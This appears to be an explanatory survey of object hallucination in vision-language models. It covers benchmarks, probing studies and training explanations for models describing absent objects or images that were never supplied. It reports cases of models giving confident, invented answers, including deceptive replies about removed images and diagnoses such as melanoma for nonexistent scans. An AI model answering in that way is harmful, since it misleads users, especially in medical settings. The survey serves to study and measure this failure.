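Newer models can also fail when asked explicitly whether something is present, if it is missing but the rest of the image strongly suggests it should be there. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) edited essential parts out of 118 images, such as the engines of an aeroplane, and checked every edit by eye. They asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. On the original images, the models correctly reported the part as visible 93% to 98% of the time. The table shows five models' answers for the edited images, where "not visible" is correct.

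| Model | Not visible (correct) | Hard to see | Clearly visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 1.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 58.5% | 16.9% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.6% | 16.9% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 47.5% | 0.8% | 51.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1% | 39.8% | 16.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest accuracy of the ten models, but it also described missing parts as clearly visible less often than any other model. In most of its errors, it described the missing part as present but hard to see. This is still a hallucination, though it would be less likely to mislead someone inspecting an aeroplane than a confident description of missing engines.

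GPT-5.2 did no better than the much older GPT-4o, so general progress between the two models doesn't seem to have helped. But with 118 images, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 4.6 points (√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 118)), so only large differences are reliable. Guo and colleagues present the set as a way to study the failure, not to rank models.

### Questions about an image that was never supplied

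The most extreme version of the problem is a question about a missing image. "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" presupposes both a fracture and an X-ray. If the user hasn't attached an X-ray, the model has no visual tokens to misread, so poor vision can't explain a wrong answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a test of this kind. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and measured how often the models' responses were deceptive. The rate was 87% for o3, an earlier reasoning model, and 9% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this situation by removing important content, such as an image, from users' requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. The two models differ in other ways, but the size of the difference suggests that this training worked, at least on questions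 like these.

Independent results are much less favourable. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories and sent them without any images to models including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models answered more than 60% of the time without expressing doubt or mentioning the missing image. When asked to identify the tissue on a nonexistent slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly 98 people in a missing crowd photograph.

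Several differences could explain why GPT-5 looks so much better in OpenAI's test. OpenAI's figure is for the reasoning mode on questions about charts, while Asadi and colleagues also tested models with little or no reasoning and used a wider range of questions. Their scoring was stricter too, because they counted every response that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty, which could include a confident general answer that described no image. OpenAI's training may also not have carried over fully to other kinds of question.

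The rates depended strongly on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most models answered confidently 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction was presumably meant to keep answers close to the image, but it also implies that an image is present. Models detected the missing image more often in chat products than through APIs, but this advantage disappeared when the prompt included a line such as "Number of attachments: 1".

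The paper's most worrying medical result comes from a test in which Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images. They asked 200 times for each of five kinds of image, including X-rays, heart traces and photographs of moles. The model named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported normal findings or refused, combined. But every prompt falsely stated that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, so these rates don't measure how often the model would invent a disease for a user who forgot the attachment. They are more relevant to automated systems, where software may tell the model that an image is attached when it failed to load.

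Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal this problem and may even reward it. Asadi and colleagues found that four frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six visual benchmarks when the images were removed. A model that asked for the missing image would have scored zero on those questions. GPT-5.1 also did worse when told that the image was missing and that it should guess than when prompted as if the image were there.

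*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes the behaviour to training data in which the image is never absent or mismatched. A model trained only on such data never learns what to do without an image, so it answers as if it had the most likely image for the question. People tend to collect images because they show something noteworthy, so the most likely image is biased towards noteworthy content, which would fit Gemini's bias towards diseases. OpenAI's training of GPT-5 was an exception in that it did include absent or mismatched images, and the behaviour then became much less frequent, as this explanation would predict.

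## Telling apart poor sight, expectation and the wording of the question

When a model describes a chair that isn't in the photograph, at least three things could have gone wrong. The model may have failed to see that the chair was missing, it may have expected a chair because the scene has a table, or it may have accepted the question's assumption that there was one. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of errors:

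- Poor sight should cause errors about present and absent objects alike, whatever the scene suggests and however the question is worded. A closer view should help.
- Expectation should cause errors mainly about absent objects that fit the scene, even when the question is direct. Changing the scene should help.
- Wording should cause errors when the question assumes the object, even if the model correctly reports the same object's absence when asked directly.

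The causes can also combine, since a model that sees poorly has more reason to rely on the scene or the question.

### How HalluScope chooses its objects

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, built the HalluScope benchmark to separate the three causes. Each image comes with one present object, one unrelated absent object and one plausible absent object. The construction has four steps:

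1. Select varied photographs. A program turns the MSCOCO captions into vectors, then repeatedly adds the photograph whose caption is furthest from those it has already chosen.
2. Establish which objects are present. Candidates come from MSCOCO's human annotations in one subset of 3,000 images, and from an object detector, Florence-2, in another. A second detector, Grounding DINO, then looks for each candidate. If it finds no match, the object counts as absent, and if its confidence exceeds 0.6, the object counts as present. In between, Qwen2-VL-7B decides, using the cropped region and a description of the whole image.
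3. Choose the plausible absent object. The program ranks objects by their association with everything in the image and takes the highest one that the checks in step 2 find absent.
4. Write four questions, one about each object and a second about the plausible absent one.

The ranking in the third step uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two objects appear together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

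PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

Here P(a) is the share of images that contain object a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, 50 contain a baseball bat, 40 contain a baseball cap and 30 contain both. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in about 0.05 × 0.04 × 1,000 = 2 images. The actual number is 15 times as high, so the PMI of the bat and cap is ln 15, or about 2.7. Suppose also that the cap's PMI is 0.6 with a person and −0.7 with a chair. HalluScope counts negative values as zero, so for an image with a bat, a person and a chair, the cap's total is 2.7 + 0.6 + 0 = 3.3.

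POPE's adversarial version ranks absent objects by how often they appear with those in the image, which favours objects that are common everywhere. PMI corrects for this but can favour rare objects instead. An object that appears in only one of the 1,000 images, next to a bat, would have a PMI of ln 20 ≈ 3.0 with the bat, higher than the cap's. This may be why a power outlet is among the top ten candidates for one of HalluScope's baseball photographs.

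In that photograph, the highest-ranked object that is absent according to the checks is a baseball cap. The present object is a bat, because it has the highest PMI with the cap of anything in the image. The random absent object is a statue.

| Object | Question |
|---|---|
| Present | "Does the image contain a baseball bat?" |
| Random absent | "Is a statue present in the image?" |
| Plausible absent | "Does the image contain a baseball cap?" |
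| Plausible absent, presupposed | "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" |

The next table gives the share of correct answers on the subset with MSCOCO's annotated objects. An answer to the last question counts as correct if it doesn't treat the object as present.

| Model | Present | Random absent | Plausible absent | Presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |
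| Molmo-7B-D (2024) | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B (2025) | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |

### What each drop in the scores isolates

Khayatan and colleagues take the high scores in the first two columns as evidence that the models see well enough. Scores fall when the absent object is plausible rather than random, which they attribute to expectation, and fall further when the question presupposes that the object is present, which they attribute to wording. The two drops are 37 and 48 points for LLaVA-1.5, 16 and 17 for Qwen2.5-VL, and 29 and 23 for InternVL3.5. They conclude that wording may influence the models even more than expectation does. In the table, only InternVL3.5 has a larger drop from expectation, but on the Florence-2 subset its larger drop also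 came from wording.

The second drop is more informative because the image and the object stay the same. LLaVA-1.5 denied the plausible object in 54.6% of images when asked directly, but rejected the presupposition in only 6.3%. So in at least 48.3% of images, it denied the object and then answered as if it were there. That is at least 88% of the images for which its direct answer was right. The same calculation gives at least 36% for InternVL3.5 and 20% for Qwen2.5-VL. Poor sight alone can't easily explain these reversals.

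The first drop is harder to interpret. A model that recognised only the kind of scene, such as a baseball game, and answered from what usually belongs there would say yes to the bat, no to the statue and yes to the cap, scoring 100%, 100% and 0%. High scores in the first two columns therefore don't show that a model can see individual objects, because the scene suggests the present object but not the random one. LLaVA-1.5's 54.6% shows that it can often do better than such a model. Where it failed, it may have relied on expectation only because it couldn't see clearly whether the object was there.

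Plausible absent objects may also look more like something in the image than random ones do. In one of HalluScope's examples, Grounding DINO gave a confidence of nearly 0.6 that a photograph contained a handbag, but the object was a shopping bag. A model that makes the same mistake has misidentified a real object, an error of sight, but its answer would lower the score meant to measure expectation.

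Some of the absence labels may also be wrong. In the baseball photograph, Florence-2 reported a baseball cap, but later checks removed it. Qwen2-VL-7B, which settles the uncertain cases, is also one of the models tested, and it has the highest score on plausible absent objects. Part of that lead could come from agreement with its own judgements. Wrong labels matter much less for the second drop. If the cap is there, a model that sees it is marked wrong on both the direct and the presupposing question, so the difference between the two scores stays the same.

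### What else changes with the presupposing question

The second drop has a different problem, which is that the answer format changes along with the presupposition. The direct questions end with an instruction to answer only yes or no, so denial is one of the two options given. The presupposing question is open and asks for an attribute, so the model has to produce the denial unprompted. The answer format alone can make a large difference, as it seems to have done for Claude Opus 4.6 on MMOOC's misleading premises.

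A fairer comparison would keep the format fixed, for example by asking "Is the baseball cap red?" and offering "yes", "no" and "there is no cap" as answers. PVFH-Bench, which also found a large drop, comes closer to this by offering a choice between two positions, but its options don't include a denial.

The scoring also differs. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, judges the open replies. It is given only the reply and the object's name, not the image or the question, and it counts ambiguous cases as correct. Like HALLUCINOGEN's judge, it can therefore miss what a short reply such as "A red letter B" assumes. This leniency can't have caused the drop, because it raises the scores on presupposing questions.

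HalluScope's judging rule makes the absolute figures less certain. Khayatan and colleagues also tested two of the models on CP-Bench, an earlier set of 750 questions with true presuppositions and 750 with false ones. CP-Bench's judge, unlike HalluScope's, sees the question, and it counts a reply as accepting the premise unless the reply clearly denies the object or declines to answer. Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 19% of CP-Bench's false presuppositions, compared with 58% on HalluScope's two subsets together. The questions also differ, so the judging rule may not explain the whole gap.

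CP-Bench also includes true presuppositions, a control that HalluScope lacks. A model that denied every object would score 100% on HalluScope's presupposing questions, because they are all about absent objects. On CP-Bench, LLaVA-1.5 treated almost every premise as true, accepting all the true presuppositions and rejecting only 0.54% of the false ones.

### Clearer evidence and stronger wording in DO-Bench

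Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*, kept the yes-or-no format and varied the view and the wording separately. They generated 124 scenes with an image model. Each scene contains one object that is out of place and lacks one typical object, which they removed by editing. To strengthen the visual evidence, they cropped the image around the out-of-place object, first with its neighbours and then alone. To strengthen the wording, they put a statement before the question. For an object that is present, the user first says it isn't in the image, using "suspect", "believe" or "am certain", and then asks whether it is.

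These statements express a belief openly, whereas HalluScope's questions presuppose that the object is present. DO-Bench calls this pressure a "prior", but it comes from the user, unlike the co-occurrence priors that a model learns in training.

Two scores summarise the results. PerceptionAbility is the share of present objects that a model recognises in the two cropped views. PriorRobust combines the errors on the full image across the neutral wording and the three stronger ones. If e₀ to e₃ are the error rates from neutral to "certain", then

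average error = (½e₀ + e₁ + e₂ + ½e₃) ÷ 3

and PriorRobust is 100 minus the mean of this figure for present and absent objects.

| Model | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B (2023) | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 81.5 | 56.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B (2024) | 85.5 | 65.7 |
| InternVL2.5-78B (2024) | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 88.7 | 81.5 |
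| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 92.7 | 91.5 |

The results for the open models look like HalluScope's. These models perceived the images fairly well but were much worse at resisting the wording of the question. Larger models didn't always resist it better, as the two versions of InternVL2.5 show. The three commercial models resisted it far better than the open ones. With only 124 scenes, though, differences of a few points mean little.

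Neither score cleanly isolates the cause it is named for. PriorRobust includes errors under the neutral wording, so a model that was wrong 40% of the time at every level would score 60 even though the wording had no effect on it. A model that always said yes would get a perfect PerceptionAbility score, because the crops show only objects that are present. Cropping also removes the scene that makes an object seem out of place, so any improvement could come from weaker expectation as well as from clearer evidence.

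The published figures can also be used to estimate how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B said yes to absent objects, which matter most for hallucination. The model recognised 44.5% of present objects across all six conditions and 81.5% in the two that used the crops, so on the full images it recognised (6 × 44.5 − 2 × 81.5) ÷ 4 ≈ 26%. Combined with its overall share of yes answers, this implies that it said yes to only about 2% of the absent objects.

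| Model | Present objects denied, full image | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78% | 62% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 53% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74% | 2% |

Qwen2.5-VL's low PriorRobust score thus comes almost entirely from denying objects that were present. DO-Bench therefore supports the claim that wording can override visual evidence, but for this model it doesn't show that wording produces hallucinated objects. On HalluScope, the same model affirmed 18.5% of plausible absent objects when asked directly and accepted 35% of the presuppositions about them. DO-Bench's yes-or-no format may have reduced such errors, or the absent objects in its synthetic scenes may be easier to rule out.

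Wang and colleagues also tested every combination of wording and view on the InternVL2.5 family. Closer views reduced false denials at each level of wording, and stronger wording increased them at each view. The two effects were roughly additive for most model sizes. Poor sight and wording can therefore both contribute to the same error, so looking for a single main cause may be partly misguided.

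### Changing the scene

HalluScope infers the effect of expectation by comparing different objects in the same image. A more direct test is to change the scene and ask about the same object again. *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this by replacing an object in an MSCOCO photograph with one that rarely appears with the remaining objects, such as a bear on skis. If a model recognises skis partly because people usually stand on them, it should recognise them less often under a bear.

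The benchmark has 757 original photographs, 1,387 edited ones and 9,709 yes-or-no questions of three kinds. Xu and colleagues tested nine models, mostly from 2024 and 2025.

| Question about | Prediction if expectation matters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An object that stayed in the image, such as the skis | Accuracy falls after the swap | Falls by 1.8 to 8.1 points |
| An absent object that often accompanies the replaced one | Accuracy rises after the swap | Rises by 0.2 to 10.2 points |
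| The inserted object, such as the bear | The model often misses it | Misses 6.8% to 29.3% |

All the changes are in the predicted direction, so expectation plays a part. But in the second row, the one that concerns hallucination, seven of the nine models improved by less than 3 points, while HalluScope's comparison between random and plausible absent objects gave drops of 11 to 37 points. One reason for the difference is that Xu and colleagues replaced a single object and left the rest of the scene, and a kitchen without its oven still suggests a refrigerator. HalluScope's total adds up the associations with every object in the image. HalluScope's larger drops may also partly reflect lookalike objects and doubtful labels, which a before-and-after comparison largely avoids.

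The third row is weaker evidence than it appears, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B may simply tend to answer no. It missed 27.3% of inserted objects, and Xu and colleagues suggest that newer models may depend more on learned associations. But it also missed 30% of the contextual objects in the original photographs, where nothing was out of place, and correctly denied 97.6% of absent objects there. Six of the nine models, including GPT-4o, found the inserted objects more often than the contextual objects in the unedited photographs, perhaps because the inserted ones were larger or more prominent.

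Removing an object from a photograph but keeping its surroundings creates an even stronger expectation, because the scene was arranged around that object. *Evaluating and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (He et al., 2025) uses this idea in a benchmark that tests whether models still "see" removed objects. In their work on routing signals, Guo and colleagues combined such images with questions that presuppose an object is present and ask about its colour, number, location or state. They asked each question about both the original and the edited photograph, and people checked the answers.

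| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B (2025) | Object present | Object removed |
|---|---|---|
| GQA-Inpaint, 120 pairs | 96.3% | 37.2% |
| OBER, 115 pairs | 100.0% | 66.8% |

This comparison answers one of the objections to HalluScope. The questions in both columns were open and asked for an attribute, and the model answered them almost perfectly when the object was there, so neither the format nor the request for an attribute is too difficult in itself. The comparison can't divide the remaining failures between expectation and wording, because both the scene and the question suggest the object. A direct question about each edited image would separate them. Another recent model, Gemma-4-26B, did better. Its combined accuracy on present and removed objects was 80.0% on GQA-Inpaint and 93.9% on OBER, so it must have been right about at least 60% and 87% of the removed ones.

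Traces left after an object is edited out of an image can also lead a model to say the object is there. *BEAF* notes that a trace such as a cat's tail can reveal to both people and models that a cat was there, and uses manual checks to catch such traces. If one remains, "yes" is partly a correct reading of the image. For DO-Bench, Wang and colleagues measured how visible each edit was and found no significant correlation with false affirmations in any of the ten models they examined. They found similar trends when they repeated the experiment on 50 real photographs. Neither check rules out subtler inconsistencies, such as an empty space where something obviously belongs.

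### How forcefully the question is put

*Tone Matters* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more insistent requests cause more hallucinations in three small open models. It used 600 synthetic images in which a detail is missing or illegible, such as the name on a badge. The object itself is usually present, so most of the errors concern its attributes. Each image has five prompts of increasing force. For a badge, the first asks whether the name is clearly visible, yes or no. The second politely asks the model to "attempt to transcribe" it, the third and fourth demand the name more firmly, and the fifth forbids refusal. Human annotators judged whether each reply invented a detail.

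The hallucination rate rose sharply from the first prompt to the second in all three models. After that, more forceful prompts didn't consistently produce more hallucination. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate fell at the third prompt, Qwen2-VL-7B's at the fourth, and MiniCPM-V 2.6's at the fifth.

The sharp rise can't be an effect of tone, because the second prompt is still polite. That prompt replaces a direct question with an open request that presupposes a readable name, which is the same combination of changes as in HalluScope. Once the prompt presupposes the name, tone seems to matter less, and in no fixed direction. This need not conflict with DO-Bench, where false denials generally rose with the user's certainty. A user who expresses certainty makes a stronger claim about the image, which a model could reasonably treat as evidence. Forbidding refusal only strengthens the demand for an answer and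 gives the model no such evidence.

Hong and colleagues suggest that hostile wording causes refusals by triggering the models' safety training. They didn't test this explanation, and a model may refuse for reasons unrelated to the missing detail. In one of their examples, a model refused to give the name at the fifth level because revealing it might compromise privacy. That refusal counts as a correct response, even though it implies that there is a legible name.

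### Mentioning an object without presupposing it

A presupposing question also mentions the object, and the mention alone might influence the answer. Research has found that text-only models give higher probability to words that have already appeared in their input, even random words, an effect called contextual entrainment. Goyal, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in *ENTRAP-VL* that the effect needs separate study in vision-language models. They built a set of 1,500 items to study it, 800 with added text and 700 with added images.

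The added text varies in its truth and in its relation to the scene. If a doormat reads "welcome", saying that it reads "departure" is false but could be true of another mat. Saying that the mat makes people lighter when they step on it is false of any mat. For a picture of the Taj Mahal with birds above it, kites and drones are related distractors because they fly. Cats and dogs are unrelated distractors, although as animals they are more like birds than kites and drones are.

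In HalluScope, both questions about the baseball cap mention it, so the mention alone can't explain the whole second drop. It could still contribute, because an open answer lets the model repeat the word "cap" and a yes-or-no answer doesn't. Loftus's fourth experiment separated the two influences in people. An equivalent test for models could add an irrelevant but true sentence about baseball caps before an open question such as "What is the batter wearing?" Goyal and colleagues' items include irrelevant true statements of this kind, but their paper reports no model results, by design.

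## What models register internally about absent objects

On HalluScope, LLaVA-1.5 often answered no when asked directly whether an absent object was present, but described the same object when the question presupposed it. Its replies alone can't show whether, while answering the presupposing question, the model lacked information about the object's absence or had that information and didn't use it. Better vision would fix only the first problem. To tell the two apart, researchers look at the hidden states that the model computes for each token at each layer.

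LLaVA's visual tokens don't depend on the question, and neither do the hidden states the language model computes from them. The image comes before the prompt, and each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, as Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*. If the states at the image tokens hold enough information for a correct "no" to "Is there a chair?", they also hold enough to reject the premise of "Where is the chair?"

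### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states. For a hidden state h, a probe for dogs computes

score = w · h + b

and reports a dog if the score is above zero. Building one takes three steps:

1. Run the model on many images, some with a dog and some without, and store the hidden states.
2. Adjust the weights w and the constant b until the score separates the two groups. The model itself doesn't change.
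3. Test the probe on new images.

High probe accuracy shows that the hidden states differ systematically between images with and without a dog, but not that the model uses the difference. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. The first is 1 if there is a dog and −1 if there isn't, but the model works out its answer entirely from the second. A probe could score 100% by reading the first number, yet changing that number would never change the model's answer.

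A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason, for example by detecting leashes and grass instead of dogs. A probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is missing either, since the model may store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) classifies probing as a correlational method and says that causal claims require changing the states and observing the effect.

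### A probe for masked dogs

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, used probes to study why models report objects that are no longer visible. To build their benchmark, POPEv2, they took 500 MSCOCO photographs from the models' training data and covered one object in each with a black rectangle. Asked directly whether the objects were present, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered yes for 95.4% of those in the original photographs but correctly answered no for only 49.0% of the masked ones.

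The probing experiment used the same model and only one kind of object, dogs. Li and colleagues trained and validated their probes on 7,000 ordinary photographs, half of them with a dog, and always prompted the model with "Is there a dog in the image?" They then tested the probes on 177 photographs in which they had masked the dog. Most probes were more than 95% accurate. At the image tokens, probe accuracy fell from 100% in the early layers of the language model to 94.92% in the last, still well above the 80.79% accuracy of the model's own answers. Li and colleagues conclude that the fault lies mainly in the output layer, which turns the final hidden state into a score for each possible next token.

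These percentages correspond to 168 of the 177 photographs for the last-layer probe and 143 for the model. The probe made only 9 errors, so it must have been right on at least 25 of the 34 photographs the model got wrong. On these figures, missing information explains at most about a quarter of the model's errors.

That estimate assumes that the probe fairly measures what the states contain. None of the 177 test photographs shows a dog, so a probe that always reported no dog would have scored 100%. Training on equal numbers of photographs with and without dogs makes such an extreme probe unlikely, but a probe biased towards "no dog" for unusual images, such as those with a large black rectangle, could still score too high. Accuracy on photographs with visible dogs would show whether this happened, but the published figures cover only the masked ones.

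The evidence that the output layer is at fault is weaker than the evidence that the hidden states contain the information. The probe averages the hidden states of many tokens, while the output layer receives only the state of the last one. Information at the image tokens may never have reached that last token, in which case the fault would lie in the layers that should have moved it there. In the deeper layers, probes on the text tokens stayed more accurate than those on the image tokens, so the information does reach the text, but averaging over the text tokens hides whether it reaches the last one.

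Li and colleagues also retrained the output layer alone, which raised the share of masked objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B denied on POPEv2 from 49% to 84%. But their other scores imply that the share of visible objects it affirmed fell from 95% to about 82%, so part of the improvement may come from a general shift toward answering no.

Dogs may also be an easy case, because the model denied the presence of 81% of masked dogs but only 49% of masked objects in general. The prompt was an explicit question, so the experiment can't show what happens when a question presupposes that the dog is there.

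### A probe for what the model will mention

Tan and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that LLaVA can form incorrect internal "beliefs" about which objects exist. They asked it to describe every object in MSCOCO photographs and trained a probe on each token's hidden states, combined across all layers. In a photograph that showed a skateboarder but no bench, the probe gave "bench" a high probability at some image tokens, and again where LLaVA wrote about "two benches". Tan and colleagues suggest the error may have begun while the model was processing the image.

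The two probes learned from different labels, however.

| | Li and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Label used in training | Whether the image contains a dog | Whether LLaVA's description mentions the object |
| Prompt | A direct question about a dog | A request for a full description |
| Evidence | 177 masked photographs | One photograph |
| What a high score indicates | The states look like those for images with a dog | The states look like those that lead LLaVA to mention the object |

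Tan and colleagues' probe predicts what LLaVA will write, which is different from what the model registers about the image. Both results can be true of the same hidden states. The states for an empty stretch of pavement might allow one probe to detect that there is no bench and another to predict that LLaVA is about to mention one.

The skateboarder example rules out the prompt as the source of the early bench signal, because the image tokens come before the prompt. But it doesn't show that the error began in the visual encoder, because the probe also used states from the language model's layers, where a co-occurrence prior could already have influenced them.

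Showing a real conflict would require running both kinds of probe on the same hallucination. If a probe trained on the images' true contents detected no bench in the skateboarder photograph, LLaVA probably had the information and didn't use it. If that probe also detected a bench, the model had probably misread the image.

### Real and hallucinated words in captions

Wu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TruthLens*, had three models caption 5,000 MSCOCO photographs and collected the last-layer hidden states for each object word. A linear classifier trained on 80% of the examples clearly separated real objects from hallucinated ones in the rest.

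The probability a model assigned to its own word was much less informative. Wu and colleagues measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real object scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Word probabilities scored about 64% for all three models. The hidden states became easier to separate with depth, mostly in the middle layers. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the difference comes from comparison with the image.

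Some of this separation could come from the words themselves. Models hallucinate some objects more often than others, and the hidden state for "chair" differs from the one for "giraffe" whatever the image shows, so a classifier could do better than chance by learning which words models often hallucinate. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models to signal whether each object was real by changing the probability of a rarely used token. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the signal scored 90.6% on MSCOCO, whose 80 categories the model had trained on, and 77.9% on a dataset with 365 categories. The drop suggests some dependence on familiar objects, but the score on the larger set is still well above chance, which suggests that the words aren't the whole explanation.

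Like Li and colleagues, Wu and colleagues blame the output layer. They took the direction v that separates the average real object from the average hallucinated one, and measured how strongly the output layer's weight matrix W responds to it:

ratio = |Wv| ÷ (|W| × |v|)

Here |W| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The ratios were 0.024 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.020 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.015 for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. Wu and colleagues call these consistently small, but a random direction would typically give about 1 ÷ √n, where n is the length of the hidden state. For n = 4,096, a common length in models of this size, that is 0.016. Two of the ratios are above this value and the third is about equal to it, so they don't show that the output layer is unusually insensitive to the difference between real and hallucinated objects.

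Captions also let the model choose which objects to mention. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) more closely matches the case of false premises. It identifies neurons that become highly active when a question contains words for things the image lacks, but the probability of answering "No" stayed low. The model seems to detect the absence without using it to answer, although a neuron that is active when something is missing need not represent its absence in a form that the rest of the model can use.

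Models sometimes fail to use such information even when it is available in plain text. When Guo and colleagues gave models evidence from external tools that part of an object was missing, some models still reported that part as present.

### Attention to the image

Seth and colleagues examined LLaVA-1.5's attention weights to find the cause of errors on HALLUCINOGEN. These weights set how much the model draws on each earlier token as it generates a new one, and they sum to 1 within each of the model's parallel attention heads. Attention to the visual tokens stayed near zero throughout the replies. Seth and colleagues propose that this lack of attention is a key factor in object hallucination.

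They averaged the weights over all attention heads and, for the visual tokens, also over the image patches, which makes a value near zero almost unavoidable. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 patches, so even if the model gave the image all of its attention, the average per patch would be 1 ÷ 576, or about 0.0017. Averaging over heads could also hide a few heads that attend closely to the relevant part of the image.

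Attention to the question's tokens fell as the replies got longer, which Seth and colleagues also report. Some of this decline is expected, because the total attention is fixed and a longer reply divides it among more tokens.

A model can still be using visual information when it pays little attention to the image. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a probe on the text tokens improved after a single layer, which suggests that those tokens had already taken in information from the image. A model that attends to the word "dog" in the question may therefore be using visual information indirectly.

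It is also unclear which question types the figure shows. Its two panels are labeled "Identification" and "Localization", but according to the caption they show localization and counterfactual questions. If the panel labels are right, visual attention was also near zero for explicit questions, which LLaVA-1.5 answers much better than counterfactual ones. Low attention would then be a poor explanation of the failure on implicit questions.

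Attention can help distinguish real objects from hallucinated ones when researchers add it up over the image patches. Wu and colleagues compared their method with others, including one that uses the share of each object word's attention that goes to the image. That method reached an AUROC of 75.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 63.7% for the word's probability. This is a correlation, but it is better evidence of a link between attention and hallucination than a low average is.

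### Noise in place of the image

In their other experiment, Seth and colleagues replaced the photographs with random noise. LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 correctly denied that the object was present far more often on localization questions than on counterfactual ones. They conclude that the models are heavily biased towards "yes". They add that the models do well on explicit questions about noise, but their table has no scores for those.

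The test measures how readily a model denies that an object is present, not how well it sees. A model could score 0% with perfect vision by accepting every premise, or 100% with no vision by denying every object. The results therefore can't support the further claim that these models lack visual understanding.

The models' answers give some evidence about whether they use the information they register. If LLaVA-1.5 often denied the object's presence on localization questions because it registered that the object was absent, it had the same information on counterfactual questions, where it rarely denied anything. But the localization prompts may also make a denial more likely whatever the image shows. Running both sets of prompts on photographs that contain the object would test this, because a model that uses the image should then stop denying that the object is there.

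### Questions whose objects always exist

If models have the information but don't use it, their training may explain why. Suppose every "Where is the …?" question in the training data names an object that is in the image. A model can then answer these questions correctly without checking that the object is there, so training doesn't reward checking. But if half of the questions that ask directly whether an object is present concern absent objects, a model that skipped the check would get about half of them wrong. Training would then teach the model to check for an object only when asked directly whether it is there.

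In *Describe, Don't Ask*, Shen, He and colleagues (2026) give this explanation for one training set, Vision-OPD-6K, in which every question asks about an object that exists. They trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on its 6,241 image regions, some with the set's questions and one with requests to describe what is visible. They then asked the models about a bicycle when the image showed a scooter, a real dog when it showed a figurine, and oranges when it showed strawberries. The models trained with questions described the missing things, while the one trained with requests for descriptions corrected the premise.

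These are selected examples, without error rates. In all three, something in the image resembles the missing object, so a mistake could also come from misidentifying what is there or reading the question charitably. The comparison also needs the original model's replies, because if that model already accepted such premises, the new questions didn't create the problem. One small dataset, used to refine an existing model, also doesn't establish what instruction data is like in general.

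The explanation is plausible and fits the earlier finding that OpenAI's training with missing images made GPT-5 better at reporting them. The HALLUCINOGEN results fit less well, because LLaVA-1.5 usually rejected false premises about location but not about removal. Either its training data differed between the two kinds of question, or something else also matters. This could be tested directly by training copies of one model on the same images with different shares of false premises, then measuring how often each copy rejects new false premises.

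Training on particular images may have a separate effect. Li and colleagues repeated their masking procedure on photographs that LLaVA-1.5 hadn't seen in training, and the model scored higher on them. A model may therefore say a masked dog is present partly because it learned to associate that photograph with a dog, even when the question presupposes nothing.

### What an existence check would look like

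For a model to verify that a chair exists before saying where it is, three things would have to happen inside it:

- It combines the word "chair" with the image to produce a state that differs according to whether a chair is present.
- That state is available before the model commits itself to a position.
- The reply depends on that state, so that changing it can turn a position into a denial or a denial into a position.

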